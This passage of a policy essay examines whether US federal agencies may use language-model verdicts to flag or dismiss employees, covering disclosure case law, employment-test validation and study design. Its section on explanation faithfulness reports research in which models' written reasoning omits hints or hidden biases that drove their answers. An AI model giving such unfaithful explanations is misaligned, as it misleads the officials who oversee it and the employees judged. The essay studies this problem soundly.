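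The best argument that an undisclosed model verdict falls under *Stone* comes from *Johnson v. Department of the Air Force* (2022). Jacob Johnson, a firefighter, failed a drug test and said he had taken one of his mother's pills by mistake. The deciding official asked his own wife, a nurse, and his brother-in-law, a nurse practitioner, who thought the chance of that was "slim to none". The Air Force argued that the relatives had only confirmed what the official already believed. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the relatives had given new opinions on the evidence and Johnson had no chance to answer them.

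By that reasoning, a model's confidence score is also a new opinion on evidence already in the file. If managers know that headquarters counts how many flags they reject, they are also under pressure to accept the model's verdict.

An agency could reply that a model is a tool for reading the file, more like a search function than an adviser. *Johnson* distinguished an earlier case in which an official interviewed staff only to confirm and clarify what was already in the record. The court also gave weight to the influence of family members, which software doesn't have. In *Hill v. Department of Defense* (2026), the Federal Circuit found no violation when the official deciding a Pentagon police officer's case received emails about further alleged misconduct. The MSPB had found that the emails merely suggested putting the officer on leave while the case was pending. *Hill* is nonprecedential,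 so it doesn't bind later panels, but it shows that the court won't treat every undisclosed message as a violation.

A Justice Department document on technical advice to decision-makers cites two cases that allowed undisclosed advice because it was based exclusively on the record. The document adds that it is often difficult to tell whether advice meets that condition. This is even harder with a language model, because its training can affect how it interprets five bullet points, and nobody can list which parts of that training mattered.

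No Federal Circuit decision appears to have settled whether an agency must disclose a model's output to the employee. The answer probably depends on what the official received. If the model lists 14 late timesheets with dates, and the employee gets the same list and the log, the output adds little that she can't answer. But an undisclosed score, ranking or recommendation to remove her gives the official something she hasn't had a chance to answer. Disclosure is also easy, since the agency can attach the output to the notice, whereas a successful *Stone* claim could leave it owing back pay.

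### Whether the explanation reflects what drove the verdict

A model's explanation helps the employee less if it leaves out what produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that affected the answer. They can't tell this from reading the explanation, so they change one feature of the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature.

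In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written working 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Working that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a complete one.

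Results vary greatly between models and tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, used pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the same question with the places swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The paper found a rate of such after-the-fact justification of 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning at length. The same Claude model did poorly in Anthropic's experiment, but reporting every influence on an answer is much harder than avoiding contradictions on factual questions.

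Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job candidates using prompts with realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. With these details, interview rates for otherwise equal candidates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models also inferred such traits from indirect cues like a candidate's college. Their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, so a rejected candidate who read only that reasoning would have had no reason to suspect it.

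The 2026 experiments on research papers provide mixed evidence. Alharbi's models described figures they had never seen, so those comments can't be accounts of evidence the models had used. In Guo's experiment, the newer Claude version's written criticisms did match its harsher verdicts, but the model may have written them to fit those verdicts.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, varied the hint experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hints took several steps to decode, the models' reasoning nearly always showed the decoding. An agency could therefore ask for work with visible steps, such as matching each timesheet to its deadline. A model can decide whether five bullet points sound essential without such steps, so its explanation can more easily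 omit what actually influenced the decision.

It also matters when the model writes the explanation. If an official asks a model in June why it flagged a clerk in May, the model has no access to the earlier run unless someone supplies a record of it. It processes the case again and generates an explanation that fits the verdict it has been shown. Even an explanation saved at the time of the verdict may be incomplete, because some providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

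### From a plausible reason to one an official has checked

Suppose a model flags a payroll clerk because her English is non-native, but nobody realises that this is the reason. When asked to explain the flag, the model writes that her work is "routine and easily absorbed by colleagues", a plausible reason produced afterwards. Her manager then opens the payroll log and finds 14 late timesheets. The manager asks her about them, rules out delays caused by other people and concludes that her work falls below the published standard for her job. The agency now has a reason that an official has checked and adopted.

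Only the manager's reason is fit for a dismissal letter. It rests on records that exist without the model, the clerk can dispute it line by line, and the manager can defend it under questioning. The model's rationale might have been correct, but until someone checks whether colleagues could take over the clerk's work, it is only a suggestion about what to investigate. Copying it into a signed letter wouldn't change that. The manager can test the letter by removing the model's output from the file and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports it.

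Checking the model's reason doesn't fully remove the bias, because the biased flag is still why the manager opened the clerk's file and not a colleague's. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem with human supervisors in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Supervisors hostile to a hospital technician's military service had made accusations against him, and a personnel officer who didn't share their hostility dismissed him after reviewing his file. The Court held that the officer's own review didn't automatically protect the hospital. But the ruling depended on the supervisors' intent to get him dismissed because of his service, and the law doesn't attribute that kind of intent to a model. The clerk would probably need evidence of how the system treated non-native writers generally, which she can't get from her own file.

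### What an employee would need to contest a verdict

Federal courts in Texas and neighbouring states have long required that a teacher facing dismissal be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. If the cause is a language model's verdict, the teacher must therefore be told enough about the verdict to challenge its accuracy.

| Item | What the employee could find out |
|---|---|
| The exact input | Whether the model read her whole report, someone else's, or one that the software had cut short |
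| The full prompt | Whether the criterion matches her published standards, and whether the wording favours one answer |
| The model and its version | Whether the agency tested the same version that judged her |
| The settings | How much chance affected the result, and whether the model could search files or the web |
| The complete output | What the model wrote before anyone shortened or edited it |
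| All other runs | Whether the agency got different answers and kept one, and how colleagues with similar work fared |
| Known error rates | How many flags turned out to be wrong, especially for people who write as she does |

She would also need to know who saw the output and when, because a *Stone* claim depends on those facts. Disclosing her colleagues' results raises privacy problems, but the agency could remove names or let a neutral expert examine the results.

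How much of this the Constitution requires depends on how the agency used the verdict. In the air traffic controllers' case, the urine tests were the only meaningful evidence against them. If an agency uses its own log to prove that an employee submitted timesheets late, the log matters most to her, and a court might not order the agency to provide the rest. If the agency relies on the verdict in its letter, she has a strong argument for getting all seven items.

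Some staff who know the prompt will write their reports to suit it, and agencies may object to disclosing it for that reason. But this is mainly a reason not to base dismissals on self-written reports. Federal employees are entitled to know their performance standards in advance, so a criterion that works only if hidden would be a more serious problem than gamed reports.

In the Houston case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted that vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping their models secret, but it didn't let that interest override the teachers' rights. If an agency can't use a secret algorithm and still give employees due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The conflict is usually smaller with a language model. An employee doesn't need the model's internal parameters to run her report through it again, or to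 change one sentence and see whether the verdict changes. The agency will often own the prompt, and if a contractor writes it, the agency can require the contractor to agree to disclosure.

The problem is harder if the provider withdraws the model before the hearing, since the employee is then in much the same position as the controllers whose samples no longer existed. Running her report through the replacement doesn't solve this, because the newer version may be far harsher or more lenient. An agency should therefore secure access to the version it used for at least as long as its cases can last, or use a downloadable model and keep a copy. Saved outputs help less, because no one can use them to test how the model would judge a corrected report.

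### Supervisors can't always explain themselves either

Defenders of model judges can fairly reply that employees cannot inspect a supervisor's mind either, and that people are often wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Model judges show the same kind of order bias. A manager's dismissal letter may be no more accurate about the real reasons for a decision than a model's rationale is.

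Because a supervisor may not know her own reasons, the law requires independent evidence, such as specific instances of poor work, and lets the employee respond to it. A supervisor can also testify about what she saw and admit that she never opened the work log. If a model read only five bullet points about the employee, questioning it later can't produce any further observations.

A model's judgment could be easier to challenge than a supervisor's in one respect, because an employee with access to the prompt and the same version of the model could test it. In an afternoon, she could check whether the model reaches the same verdict again, and whether the verdict changes when the report is in better English. Nobody can run these tests on a supervisor, who would remember the first judgment. If the agency withholds the prompt and the model, the employee can't run them either, and she has no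 witness to question.

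## What a validation study would have to show

Rerunning a verdict helps an employee only after the model has flagged her. An agency that plans to rely on thousands of verdicts has to test the model's judgments before anyone's job depends on them, and decide before testing which results would make it drop the plan.

### Validity as an argument

Vendors often offer a single accuracy figure as proof that a system is valid. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed a more demanding approach in *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992), which Zhu cites in the work on the reliability of model judges. Anyone who wants to use a score first states what they will take it to mean and what they will do with it. They then list every claim that this use depends on and look hardest for evidence on the weakest one. Good evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence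 on another.

An agency that acts on a model's reading of a payroll clerk's weekly reports depends on at least four claims:

1. The model applies the published standard for her job to what she wrote.
2. It would reach the same verdict on another run, and on her report from another ordinary week.
3. What she writes reflects how well she does the whole job.
4. People who get a flag should face the consequence that the agency has in mind.

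A vendor can check most of the first two claims with reruns and rewrites. The third is the weakest, because five bullet points leave out so much, so the agency should test it first. It could score the reports of 200 clerks and compare the scores with the clerks' audited error rates. With 200 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.14, small enough to tell a useful relationship from none. If there is none, the agency can skip the steps below and save their cost.

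According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, much of the research on model judges establishes mainly face validity, which means only that the output looks sensible. Language models nearly always pass that test because they write fluently even when they are wrong.

### The standards for employment tests

Employers have faced the same problem with aptitude tests for decades. The main US rules on it are the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted with three other agencies. They cover any procedure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including whether to keep someone, so they would cover a model that flags people for dismissal.

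An employer has to validate a procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group, and can do so in three accepted ways. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with important parts of job performance, such as a clerk's audited errors. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as attention to detail. Only a criterion-related study looks promising for work reports, because writing bullet points isn't a payroll clerk's job and nobody has shown which trait the bullets would measure.

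Several of the detailed rules fit model judges well. Employers should score everyone under standardised conditions, and an unannounced model update would change those conditions. A cut-off should normally match ordinary expectations of acceptable work, and always flagging the lowest-scoring 10% doesn't meet that standard. Evidence that supports a pass-or-fail screen may not support a ranking, so an agency that had validated its flags couldn't assume that a ranked layoff list was valid too. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

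Under the four-fifths rule, the best-known part of the EEOC guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule works badly for dismissals, where being selected means keeping the job. Suppose a model flags 2% of White employees and 10% of Hispanic employees. Their retention rates are 98% and 90%, and 90 is about 92% of 98, so the system passes even though it flags Hispanic employees five times as often. The guidelines also say that smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. An agency should compare the flag rates directly.

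The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes principles for validating personnel tests, which it last revised in 2018. In January 2023 it took the position that AI-based assessments for hiring and promotion should meet the same standards as traditional tests, according to SIOP's *Recent Statements*. It would be odd to hold assessments used to support dismissal to a lower standard.

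### The Guidelines in late 2026

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In a 9 June opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, described them as still in effect but concluded that their validation rules are unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination, and courts have long read it to cover disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. The Office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. It also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study alone. On its reading, tests and other workplace requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves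 a valid business purpose.

Former leaders of the enforcement agencies disagree. They point out that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has for years treated Title VII's two kinds of claim as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

OPM acted on the opinion within weeks by removing the references to the Guidelines from its personnel regulations, effective 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reported. But it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. The EEOC planned to rescind its own guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised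 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

Rescission wouldn't repeal Title VII. If an employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must still prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. National Law Review notes that employers would still face these claims but would lose the agreed method of proving their defence. SIOP strongly opposes rescission partly for that reason.

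This dispute matters less for a model judge because the dismissal statutes already call for accurate evaluation on job-related criteria, whatever the employee's race or sex. A good study would also help under either reading of Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel wants employees to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. If a test changes only the English in a report and the verdict changes too, that is unusually direct proof of causation.

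### What LLJ Cards adds

The employment standards predate language models, so they don't mention prompts or versions. *LLJ Cards* fills much of that gap with 45 questions on five cards. The context card covers what the judge is for, which cases it will see and whom the task affects. The criteria card covers what the judge is supposed to measure, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. Two more cards record how the developers tried out and tested different versions, along with the final model, date, settings, prompt and scoring rule. The last card covers how well the judge works, what harm wrong results could do and when to re-evaluate or retire it.

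Three of the framework's questions would have been awkward for the programmes of 2025. Question 12 is whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. Question 44 compares the social effects of using the judge with those of the alternatives, and question 45 covers the harm that could follow if people use the scores to make decisions. The framework also starts from the principle that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, so a vendor's judge that grades customer emails well would still need a new test on staff.

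The cards set no pass marks, however, so an agency could answer all 45 questions honestly and still have a bad system. *LLJ Cards* illustrates the framework with text summaries, safety training and data labelling, where it accepts that even moderate agreement may sometimes be enough if it is in line with the state of the art. That is reasonable for labelling tweets, but a dismissal isn't fair merely because no other model would have done better.

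### Fixing the use and the reference standard

Suppose an agency wants a model to read payroll clerks' reports and work logs and flag clerks whose performance may be unacceptable, so that a manager reviews the file. Before any testing, the agency writes down that use, the published standard, the cut-off and the highest false-flag rate it will accept. It gives the document to someone outside the project, such as the agency's inspector general, so that the team can't redefine success after seeing the results. If the agency later wants to propose dismissals based on the same flags, it needs a new study, because a wrong flag would then do far more harm.

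The reference standard comes from panels of, say, three people who know payroll work. They see the whole file, including the logs, past appraisals, the supervisor's account and the clerk's explanation of anything that went wrong. They don't see the model's output, and each writes down a rating before they discuss the case. If single ratings correlate at 0.52, as supervisors' ratings do, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.76. Panel ratings may be more reliable than that because the members all read the same full file, and the agency should publish how often they agree.

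The study has to include the files on which the expert panel disagrees. Most of them will be close to the cut-off, so dropping them would make the model look more accurate than it is, just as leaving out ties does when a model compares chatbots. If three experts with the full file can't agree that someone's work is unacceptable, the study should count the model's flag on that person as a false positive.

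### Testing the frozen system

The team then freezes the model version, the prompt, the settings and the software that prepares the files. It has to test on files it didn't use to develop the prompt. Each occupation needs its own test, because success with payroll clerks is hardly evidence about safety inspectors, whose mistakes may not show up in any record for years.

The study would next need pairs of files that differ in one respect. Some pairs should differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as non-native English, wording polished by a chatbot or a different name. Other pairs should have a difference that matters, such as two late timesheets in one log and 40 in the other. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed some kinds of real change more often than others, so these pairs should cover several kinds of failure, including late work, wrong payments and missing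 records.

*LLJ Cards* also recommends listing things the judge must never do, since people often find these easier to specify than good behaviour. A sensible first rule would be "Never flag anyone because a record is blank." Testing the judge against that rule would have exposed the fault behind the ceiling-lift verdict at Veterans Affairs.

Calibration matters most near the cut-off, and the agency should check it on a sample with the same share of poor performers as its real workforce. It should then compare false-flag rates across groups, counting only people whom the panels judged acceptable. A gap in these rates is harder to excuse than a gap in overall flag rates, which might reflect differences in the work. If the panels share the model's bias against non-native writing, though, this comparison will miss it, and only the paired files will reveal it. If there is a gap, the agency should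 change the prompt or stop using the model. Setting a different cut-off for each race would itself be discrimination.

### Supervisors with and without the model

Because reviewers may follow the model's mistakes, the study needs three arms: supervisors alone, the model alone, and supervisors who see the model's output. All three are compared with the same panels' judgements. It would be worth adding a fourth arm in which supervisors get a plain list of late timesheets and corrected errors from the payroll database. If supervisors judge as well with the list as with the model's output, the agency doesn't need a language model, and an employee bringing a Title VII claim could cite the list as an equally effective alternative.

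These comparisons require many files. Suppose supervisors alone wrongly flag 2% of acceptable clerks and the model would help them halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, the agency needs about 2,300 acceptable clerks in each arm. It needs fewer if different supervisors assess the same files under different conditions.

### A year in shadow

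If the system passes, the agency runs it on live work for a full appraisal year while nobody acts on the results. A year covers tax season, staff holidays and other conditions that a sample of old files may miss. The verdicts have to stay hidden from managers, because a manager who has seen one can't easily forget it, and a deciding official who has seen one may have to disclose it to the employee. If a panel discovers a serious problem, such as payments to the wrong people, it should report it using evidence from the file, without citing the model.

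Even a year of good trial results will probably make the system look better than it is, because employees have little reason to tailor their writing to the model until its verdicts can affect their jobs. The agency should therefore keep sending randomly chosen files to panels after the launch.

A validation study also needs numerical rules for suspending the system. If the true false-flag rate is 0.1%, a check of 3,000 acceptable employees should find about three false flags, and it would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven would be a good reason to suspend the system during an investigation. Guo found that verdicts changed a lot between two versions of Claude, so any change of model, prompt or settings should also suspend the system until the agency has rerun the tests. The old files can serve for a quick check, but each retest also needs some new ones, because developers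 who keep tuning a prompt against the same files will eventually fit it to those particular files.

### How many cases the claim needs

At the 2% base rate used earlier, a false-flag rate of about 0.1% is what it takes for 95% of flags to be right. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false flags among *n* acceptable employees is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency needs enough cases that a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were 0.1%:

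0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut which says that if *n* cases produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Each false flag raises the number of cases needed to support the same limit.

| False flags found | Acceptable employees needed to show a rate below 1% | Acceptable employees needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
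|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,750 |

An agency that plans for exactly 3,000 cases risks rejecting a model that is good enough. A model whose true rate of false flags is 0.05%, half the allowed maximum, would get through 3,000 cases without a false flag only about 22% of the time. For that model to have an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need to test it on about 19,400 acceptable employees and allow up to 12 false flags.

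To show a rate below 0.1% for each of five groups, the agency needs about 3,000 acceptable employees in each, or 15,000 altogether. To be 95% confident that all five claims are true at once, it needs about 4,600 in each, or 23,000, using a standard correction. Small groups may never reach that number. With 400 acceptable employees and no errors, the best an agency can show is a rate below about 0.75%. When numbers are too small, the EEOC guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at similar use elsewhere.

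Each case also has to come from a different person. Fifty weekly reports from each of 60 clerks make 3,000 reports, but if the errors on any one clerk's reports have a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 reports provide only as much information as about 67 independent cases.

Mistakes by the panels can also distort the result. A random sample of 3,060 employees would include about 61 poor performers at the 2% base rate, and a model that caught 90% of them would correctly flag about 55. A panel that wrongly cleared one in 20 of those 55 would create about three apparent false flags, enough to fail a model that had made none. A second panel should therefore re-examine every case on which the model and the first panel disagree, mixed in with other files so that its members can't tell which cases are disputed.

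A model that never flagged anyone would pass the false-flag test, so the study also has to measure how many poor performers the model misses. Sixty-one poor performers are too few to estimate this precisely. If the model flagged 55 of them, its true detection rate could be between about 80% and 95%. To narrow that range, the agency would have to add files from poor performers it had identified in other ways.

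If three panellists each spend four hours on every one of 3,060 files, the reading will take as much time as about 18 people working full time for a year. To check only for false flags, they could read the flagged files and a random sample of the rest. This would take far less work but reveal little about whom the model misses. A large agency that hopes to screen 100,000 people could manage either version. A small agency with 40 payroll clerks can't run such a study alone, and would have to join other agencies whose staff do the same work or go without the model.

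### Which legal demands a study can meet

| Legal demand | Evidence that would meet it | Can an accuracy figure meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the employee knew in advance | A dated copy of her standards, and a prompt that matches them | No |
| Specific instances of poor work | Dated records that an official has checked | No |
| Proof by substantial evidence or a preponderance | Those records, with testimony from people who saw the work | Not alone |
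| Notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond | The notice, her reply and signs that the official considered it | No |
| An acceptable risk of error under *Mathews* | False-flag rates with and without human review | Largely |
| No undisclosed material under *Stone* | A log of everything the deciding official received, matched to what she received | No |
| A means of checking a decisive score, as in the Houston case | The exact input, prompt and model version, kept available for reruns | No |
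| Job-relatedness under Title VII if there is a disparate impact | Comparison with the panels, error rates by group and a test of alternatives | Largely |
| A reasoned choice of method by the agency | A study finished before adoption, with an explanation of the cut-off | Partly |
| Records accurate enough to be fair | A sample of model summaries checked for invented and missing facts | Partly |
| A genuine reason for abolishing a job | Budget, workload and reorganisation papers | No |
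| A decision by someone with legal authority | The official's own decision and reasons | No |

The demands marked "No" concern what the agency owes the individual employee. A clerk judged by a model that is right 99.9% of the time is still entitled to hear what she did wrong and to respond.

### How much proof each use needs

Summarising reports requires the least validation. If an agency checked 300 summaries against the original reports and found no invented facts, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of summaries contained any. It should also count omissions and link each summary to the original report.

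If the model is used to choose which reports people review, the agency also has to check a sample of the reports it doesn't flag. The agency can tolerate a much higher false-flag rate in this use, provided that a flag leads only to a conversation and that no group gets far more than its share of flags. The paired files and the group comparison are still essential, because reviewers will find more faults in a group whose work they check more often, even if that work is no worse.

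An agency would need to run the whole study, including the arm in which supervisors see the model's output, before using a model to recommend dismissal. The safeguards in M-25-21 would presumably apply too, and the agency would have to choose and defend its own maximum error rate. No study would be enough to let a model dismiss a tenured employee by itself, because the law requires a person to consider her reply. An agency might lawfully skip the study for employees without tenure, who have the fewest other ways to correct a mistake.

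### Whether the need for a job can have a right answer

The design depends on panels that can tell which verdicts are right. That is difficult when judging an employee's performance and may be impossible when judging whether a job is needed, because the need for a job is partly a political choice.

A study can still test the factual part. Panels can establish whether a statute requires the work, who else is qualified to do it and how long the backlog is, and the study can compare the model's answers with theirs. Past vacancies offer another check. If a model had called a post unnecessary and the post then stood empty for a year, the agency could see whether deadlines slipped. This evidence would be better than none, though biased towards posts that managers thought they could spare.

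The agency could measure how much of the verdict is political by giving the same files to two sets of panels, one told to put speed of service first and the other savings. If the panels disagreed about 30% of the jobs, those jobs would have no correct answer until someone with authority chose between speed and savings. Once the agency's leaders had chosen and published a rule, a study could test whether the model applied it correctly. Until then, the objection holds against any model that labels a job "non-critical", and the answer to question 12 of *LLJ Cards* should be no.

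### Whether a person should decide even if the model errs less

Some people would object to letting a model dismiss anyone, even if it passed every test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about legal judgement. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90. When another model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the expert committee's. One judge concluded that AI may help with mechanical work but must never "decide for us".

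The poor marks only weakly support "never", because two of the three models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind the best of late 2026, and a newer model might satisfy the committee. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on exam results. An official can answer questions under oath, change her mind after hearing the clerk, show mercy that no standard provides for, and lose her own post if she abuses her power. A model can't do any of this in a way that makes someone answerable to the clerk.

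But if the model makes fewer mistakes, leaving the decision to officials for the sake of accountability means that more people are wrongly dismissed. Suppose that, among 1,000 proposed dismissals, officials would wrongly approve 50 and a model only 20. If officials decided, 30 more people would wrongly lose their jobs, and it might matter little to them that somebody accountable had signed the letter. Officials are also less accountable in practice than in theory, as the typed signature on the humanities notices showed.

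An agency can get much of the benefit of a more accurate model without giving it the power to dismiss. An official could build the case from the records and decide first. The agency would then use the model only to look for signs of wrongful dismissal: charges the records don't support, missing explanations, or colleagues with the same record who kept their jobs. If the model found a problem, a second official would have to review the case before the employee lost her job. If it found nothing, the agency couldn't cite that as evidence against her. A false alarm would cause some delay, and if the model missed a problem, the employee would still have the same hearing and appeal she has now. The agency would still have to test whether officials became careless because they expected the model to catch their mistakes.
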